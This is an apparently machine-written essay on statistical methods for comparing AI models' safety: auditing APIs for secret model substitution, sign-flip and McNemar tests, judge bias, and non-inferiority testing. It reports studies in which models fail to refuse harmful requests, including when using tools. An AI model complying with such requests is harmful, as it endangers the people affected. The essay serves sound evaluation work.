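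For answers to the same prompt, their statistic takes the average similarity of two answers from the same source and subtracts the average similarity of two answers from different sources. Their preferred similarity score counts the positions where two answers have the same character or token. If we instead score answers as pass or fail and still compare only within prompts, the statistic estimates a multiple of the average squared prompt effect, so differences in opposite directions on different prompts don't cancel.

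With about ten answers per prompt on 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted both the full-precision and 16-bit weights as legitimate, and flagged an interface only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

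*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the test less reliable, with power below 20% to detect quantization of smaller models. The distance between two genuine copies of the same model could also be large, because providers run different software. This is the same problem as in the example of one and eight GPUs, and here it could lead to a false accusation.

*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with it by widening the null hypothesis. Honest providers choose their own sampling temperatures, penalties for repetition and default instructions, so the null is that *some* legitimate configuration of the advertised model produced the answers. The procedure has three steps:

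1. Score how surprising each answer is under the advertised model.
2. Find the single temperature that best accounts for the batch as a whole.
3. Count the answers that remain highly surprising, and flag the interface if there are more than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would usually produce.

On 26 interfaces that appeared honest, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a provider secretly sent 10% of 200 requests to another model, the method had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of a rank-based test, adapted to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, had zero power against 10% substitution. In one setting, API-TAIL also never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. The substitute there was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer.

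Monitoring an interface over time avoids some of these difficulties, because the reference is the same interface at an earlier date. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 interfaces over more than four months and concludes that undisclosed changes are "pervasive". Its method needs the probability the model assigned to a token, which some providers don't reveal. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

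*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) states the null hypothesis as unchanged model parameters, but a safety evaluator cares about whether the behaviour changed, whatever the cause. A new system prompt or content filter can change the answers without changing the parameters, and a small change to the parameters may leave the answers to a given list of prompts the same.

Even a real change in the text may have little to do with safety. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation ($R^2$ = 0.39) between their distance measure and differences in accuracy on a coding benchmark. A flagged interface might be phrasing the same refusals differently, or it might have stopped refusing. To find out which, the evaluator has to run the safety prompts again, several times each.

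## Reading published safety comparisons

A published comparison usually gives two failure rates and sometimes a p-value. Authors tend to report a low p-value as "A is less safe than B" and a high one as "A and B are equally safe". The sign-flip test does not directly justify either statement, although a low p-value supports more than the claim that the models differ on some prompt.

### What a one-sided rejection shows

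In the original 200-prompt example, A alone failed on 18 prompts and B alone on 6. The one-sided p-value is the share of relabellings that make A look at least this much worse than B. Here it is 0.011, half the two-sided value of 0.023.

Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, show that a one-sided test of the sharp null is often also valid for a much wider hypothesis, the **bounded null**. In a model comparison, the bounded null is that B does at least as badly as A on every prompt, by any amount, which may vary from prompt to prompt. Rejecting it means that A is worse than B on at least one prompt.

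The test remains valid because the sharp null is the hardest version of the bounded null to reject. A relabelling makes A look at least as bad as the real labels do exactly when the differences on the swapped prompts sum to zero or less. If A had failed on one more prompt, some of those sums would be higher and none would be lower, so the p-value could only stay the same or fall. If the bounded null is true, randomly turning some of A's passes into failures can make A as likely to fail as B on every prompt. The sharp null is then true for the altered results, so their p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The real A has no more failures than the altered one, so its p-value is at least as high and is also 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

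*Beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and Miratrix, 2017), an earlier version of the work, gives an example with 16 units, half of them treated. The treated units score 1.13 higher on average. The one-sided p-value is 0.040 for the hypothesis that the treatment affects no unit, 0.027 for the hypothesis that it lowers two scores, and 0.002 for the hypothesis that it lowers every score by 1.

The result holds for any test statistic that never falls when a treated score rises or an untreated score drops. The difference in means meets this condition, but Student's *t* can fall when a treated score rises, because one very high score can increase the standard error proportionally more than the difference. This matters only for unpaired runs, because in the ordinary sign-flip test for paired runs, Student's *t* gives the same p-value as the difference in means.

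The later paper also estimates how many units a treatment affects. In data on 40 people, half of whom had been exposed to benzene, Caughey and colleagues conclude with 90% confidence that exposure increases chromosome damage in at least 15 of them. A similar calculation works for prompts. If A were worse than B on only three prompts, removing those three could leave a split as even as 15 to 6, so the one-sided p-value would be at most 0.039. Removing four could leave 14 to 6, with a p-value of 0.058. So at the one-sided 5% level, A is worse than B on at least four of the 200 prompts.

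Caughey and colleagues rely on random assignment, which most model comparisons lack. The argument above instead requires the altered A's scores to be exchangeable with B's, so the evaluator still has to run both models under the same conditions and grade them the same way. With graded scores, "at least as badly" must also mean that B is at least as likely as A to reach each level of harm. Equal average harm is not enough, as the example of rare severe harm showed.

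A rejection is most useful against a claim that a new model is at least as safe as the old one on every request. It does not by itself show that the new model is less safe on average.

### Two totals do not determine the paired result

Many papers publish too little data for a reader to run even this test. The missing numbers can matter a lot, as an older paper about models that have long since been replaced shows. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. It called the result a "Pareto improvement" because models such as o1 complied with fewer harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones.

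Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked whether the results on two public benchmarks support that claim. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful requests, and XSTest has 250 harmless ones that can sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon. The original paper showed the results in a chart, so Beyer and colleagues counted pixels to estimate the totals for o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then ran an unpaired test on each benchmark, as if the two models had answered separate sets of prompts.

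| | StrongREJECT | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| o1 correct | 274 of 313 | 232 of 250 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | 247 of 313 | 222 of 250 |
| Unpaired test | z = 2.9, p ≈ 0.004 | z = 1.55, p ≈ 0.12 |
| Paired test, no shared failures | z = 2.6 | z = 1.5 |
| Paired test, Claude fails every prompt that o1 fails | z = 5.2 | z = 3.2 |

A claim of improvement on both benchmarks requires both results to be significant. Beyer and colleagues therefore conclude that these two datasets do not support the claim, though they add that OpenAI's larger internal evaluations do.

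The last two rows are not in their analysis. They come from the large-sample version of McNemar's test, which divides the difference between the two discordant counts by the square root of their sum. Write $F_A$ and $F_B$ for the two models' total failures, with $F_A$ the larger. The shared failures cancel in the difference, so it is always $F_A - F_B$. The sum depends on how many failures the models share, so the totals give only a range:

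$$\frac{F_A - F_B}{\sqrt{F_A + F_B}} \;\le\; z \;\le\; \sqrt{F_A - F_B} .$$

The lower limit applies when the models share no failures, and the upper limit applies when the other model also fails every prompt that the safer model fails. If $F_A + F_B$ exceeds the number of prompts, the models must share some failures, which raises the lower limit. On StrongREJECT, Claude has 66 failures and o1 has 39, so z lies between 27/√105 and √27.

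The StrongREJECT result is significant however many failed prompts the two models share. The XSTest result depends on that number, and the exact McNemar test would be significant at the 5% level if Claude also failed at least 13 of the 18 prompts that o1 failed. The unpaired test gives roughly what the paired test would if the models failed independently. Models often fail on the same difficult prompts, so the paired z-scores were probably higher than the unpaired ones. Beyer and colleagues are right that the published totals do not establish an improvement on both benchmarks, but a paired test of the same answers might have done so.

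*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) publishes the counts a reader needs to recompute the p-value. The study compares languages rather than models, giving each of four open models the same 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. Aya-23-8B refused 82 of the requests only in English and 4 only in Somali.

The result of a comparison also depends on what the evaluator scores. In Dahir's counts, Aya refused 83 requests in English and 5 in Somali, but it complied with 17 in English and only 4 in Somali. The other 91 Somali answers were off topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. If Dahir had counted harmful compliance instead of refusals, Aya would have looked safer in Somali.

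### Graders that treat the two models differently

The StrongREJECT totals came from an automated judge. People also checked the answers and judged 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's to be correct. With these percentages, the unpaired test by Beyer and colleagues gives a p-value of about 0.38, compared with 0.004 for the automated judge's totals. The judge had understated Claude's score by 11.1 percentage points and o1's by 4.5, which explains most of the original gap. The exact paired p-value is again unknown, but for a gap of about six requests in 313 it could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.5.

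A judge's mistakes do not always bias a comparison. Suppose a judge flags a real violation with probability *s* and wrongly flags an acceptable answer with probability *f*. A model that truly fails with probability *p* then has a recorded failure rate of

$$s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

The judge's sensitivity is *s* and its specificity is 1 − *f*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these two rates to correct raw scores. If *s* and *f* are the same for both models, the recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*. A poor judge then makes a real difference harder to detect, but two models that behave alike still have exchangeable scores.

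If *s* or *f* depends on the model, exchangeability fails even when the models behave alike. For example, if the judge caught every real violation on StrongREJECT, it must have wrongly flagged about 5% of o1's acceptable answers and 12% of Claude's. If the judge had those error rates on two models that each truly fail 9% of the time, their recorded failure rates would be about 13% and 20%. With 313 prompts and independent errors, the sign-flip test would reject in more than half of such evaluations. The recorded scores would differ in distribution, but only because of the judge's errors.

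Beyer and colleagues also compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million answers from 25 models. The disagreement between the judges depended on the model, with biases of up to 24%. It differed even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. At least one judge must therefore treat some models differently from others.

The standard correction subtracts *f* from the recorded rate and divides the result by *s* − *f*, using estimates of both from a sample of human-labelled answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against applying estimates from one model's answers to another model. On biology questions from a capability benchmark, one judge's *s* − *f* was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any mismatch. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using a shared correction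 led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check about 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. This check would expose a judge that fails badly on the new answers, but could easily miss the kind of bias in the o1 case. With 100 acceptable answers from each model, the difference between error rates of 5% and 12% is only about 1.8 standard errors.

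### A high p-value is not evidence of equal safety

Suppose a new model A and its predecessor B each answer the same 200 prompts once. Only A fails on 10 of the prompts, and only B fails on 6. The sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.45, and the developer wants to report that A is as safe as B.

The observed gap is two percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 points for the population of prompts. The 95% interval runs from about −1.9 to 5.9 points, so A may fail almost six points more often than B. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant p-value is expected if two methods are equivalent, but also if the study is too small to tell them apart.

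To support the developer's claim, the analyst needs a **non-inferiority test**, whose null hypothesis is that A is worse than B by at least some margin, say three points. The analyst rejects this hypothesis only if the one-sided 95% upper limit for the gap is below three. Here the limit is 2 + 1.645 × 2.0, or about 5.3, so the analyst cannot reject it. An **equivalence test** must also rule out that A is better by three points or more, so the whole 90% interval must lie between −3 and 3. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives both rules, along with an instruction to choose the margin before the evaluation.

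These tests need many prompts. If A and B are equally safe across the population and disagree on 8% of prompts, an evaluator needs about 550 prompts for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority at a three-point margin. A one-point margin needs nine times as many. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates that showing equivalence within two points takes 2,164 questions on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but only 749 on the harder GPQA. In a paired comparison, the number needed depends on how often the two models disagree, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more questions.

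Some studies report both kinds of test. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses exact McNemar tests and non-inferiority tests with a three-point margin on 542 tasks. The 4-bit version of a 3-billion-parameter model passed the non-inferiority test easily. The 4-bit versions at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters narrowly failed it, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.051.

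*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows that a difference can be statistically significant yet small enough to count as equivalence. One of its comparisons tests ReAct, a format in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Across all four benchmarks combined, the change in safety scores was statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.017) but smaller than two points, the study's threshold for the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. When the benchmarks were analyzed separately, ReAct met the same margin on three of the four.

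A single margin may also be too large for rare failures. If the old model, B, fails on 2% of prompts, an evaluator using a three-point margin could accept a new model that fails more than twice as often. For severe harms, I would set the margin as a fraction of B's failure rate, even though the evaluator would need far more prompts.

If both models are deterministic and the claim is only about these 200 prompts, A's gap is exactly two points, which meets the margin. Even then, A fails on 10 prompts that B handles safely, and those failures may matter more to the developer than the average.

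### Why flipping signs gives no exact interval for the average

A textbook way to get a confidence interval from a randomization test is to **invert** the test. To test a gap of *c*, the analyst subtracts *c* from every difference and flips the signs of the results. The interval contains every value of *c* that the test does not reject.

The exact guarantee for this interval requires the same shift $c$ on every prompt, because $d_i - c$ must be symmetric around zero for each prompt. With one pass/fail run per model, $d_i$ can only be −1, 0 or 1. No distribution on those values is symmetric around 0.02, so a uniform shift of two percentage points is impossible.

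The fixed-score version has the same problem. *Pre-analysis protocol for an observational study on the effects of adolescent sports* (2022) notes that a unit that already scores 1 cannot go up by 1. Wilson (2026) adds in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* that a constant nonzero effect would require every untreated unit to have the same outcome.

For the 10 to 6 split, the inverted interval is nearly identical to the one from −1.9 to 5.9, because subtracting a small shift barely changes the spread of the differences. It is therefore a reasonable approximation for a large sample of independently drawn prompts, but coming from a randomization test does not make it exact.

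Caughey and colleagues show that when effects vary in a randomized experiment, a one-sided inverted interval still covers the *largest* individual effect. In the benzene data, the interval for the increase in the percentage of damaged cells starts at 14.2 points. Without assuming a constant effect, we can conclude only that at least one person's increase is that large, and the average may be lower. The usual interpretation, that everyone's increase is at least 14.2 points, requires that assumption.

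Wilson's exact method for the average effect in matched pairs relies only on a coin toss within each pair. An evaluator could use it after tossing a coin for each prompt to decide which model runs first. The method searches all patterns of effects that average zero or less for the one that is hardest to reject.

In the original example, A alone failed on 18 prompts, B alone on 6, both on 12 and neither on 164. Take the hypothesis that A caused no net increase in failures in the slots where it ran. The hardest pattern to reject is this one:

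- On the 12 prompts that both models failed, A caused its own failure, and B would have passed in A's slot.
- On 12 of the prompts that both passed, A prevented a failure that B would have had in its slot.
- On every other prompt, B would have received the same score as A in A's slot.

A's net effect is then zero. If B had run in both slots, 48 prompts would have been discordant, with 30 failures in A's slots and 18 in B's. The one-sided p-value for that split is 0.056, compared with 0.011 for the sharp null. The evaluator can conclude at the 5% level that A did worse in at least one slot, but not that it did worse overall.

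The pattern is far-fetched because it requires two runs of B to disagree on 48 of 200 prompts. Running B twice on every prompt would show whether that much disagreement is plausible. Wilson's method does not use such evidence because it assumes nothing beyond the coin tosses.

### Refusals with and without tools

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, October 2026) reports 33 McNemar tests, one for each of 11 models on each of three benchmarks. Each model received harmful requests with accompanying images, once without tools and once with tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. In all 33 tests, more requests changed from a refusal to a failure when tools were available than changed the other way, and every p-value was below 0.05.

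The weakest result was for Kimi-K2.5 on VLSBench, which has 2,241 requests. The model refused 236 of them only without tools and 192 only with tools, which gives a p-value of 0.038. It therefore refused 44 fewer requests with tools, a drop of 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 3.8 points. All 33 results remain significant after Holm's correction, which BioDisclose uses.

The test is hardly needed to reject the sharp null for Kimi-K2.5. Takehi and colleagues ran the open-weight models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so only the tools, rounding or inconsistent grading could have changed the 428 outcomes.

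The p-value of 0.038 is more informative about similar requests outside the benchmark. But the 2,241 requests are not independent random draws, so the evidence that tools make Kimi-K2.5 fail more often on average is weaker than the p-value suggests. The results of all 33 tests go in the same direction, which is much stronger evidence for a general effect of tools than this one result.

Judge bias could still explain a gap of two points. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and tools change how answers read. Among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, 52% of the answers with tools opened by describing the image, compared with about 19% of those without. People agreed with GPT-5.2 on 97 of 100 answers drawn from all the models and benchmarks, but a sample this small cannot rule out an error rate two points higher for answers with tools. The larger gaps are harder to explain this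 way. With GLM-5V-Turbo on HoliSafe, for example, 852 requests changed from a refusal to a failure and 296 changed the other way.

These counts compare each model with itself, so they can't show whether one model is safer than another. But readers can use them to check the published failure rates, because the difference between the two discordant counts, divided by the number of requests, must equal the change in the rate. For Kimi-K2.5 on VLSBench, the two figures roughly agree, at 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points. For Kimi-K2.6 on the same benchmark, counts of 243 and 89 among 2,241 pairs of answers imply an increase of 6.9 points, but the paper's table of failure rates shows 16.8, so the two figures can't both describe the same pairs.
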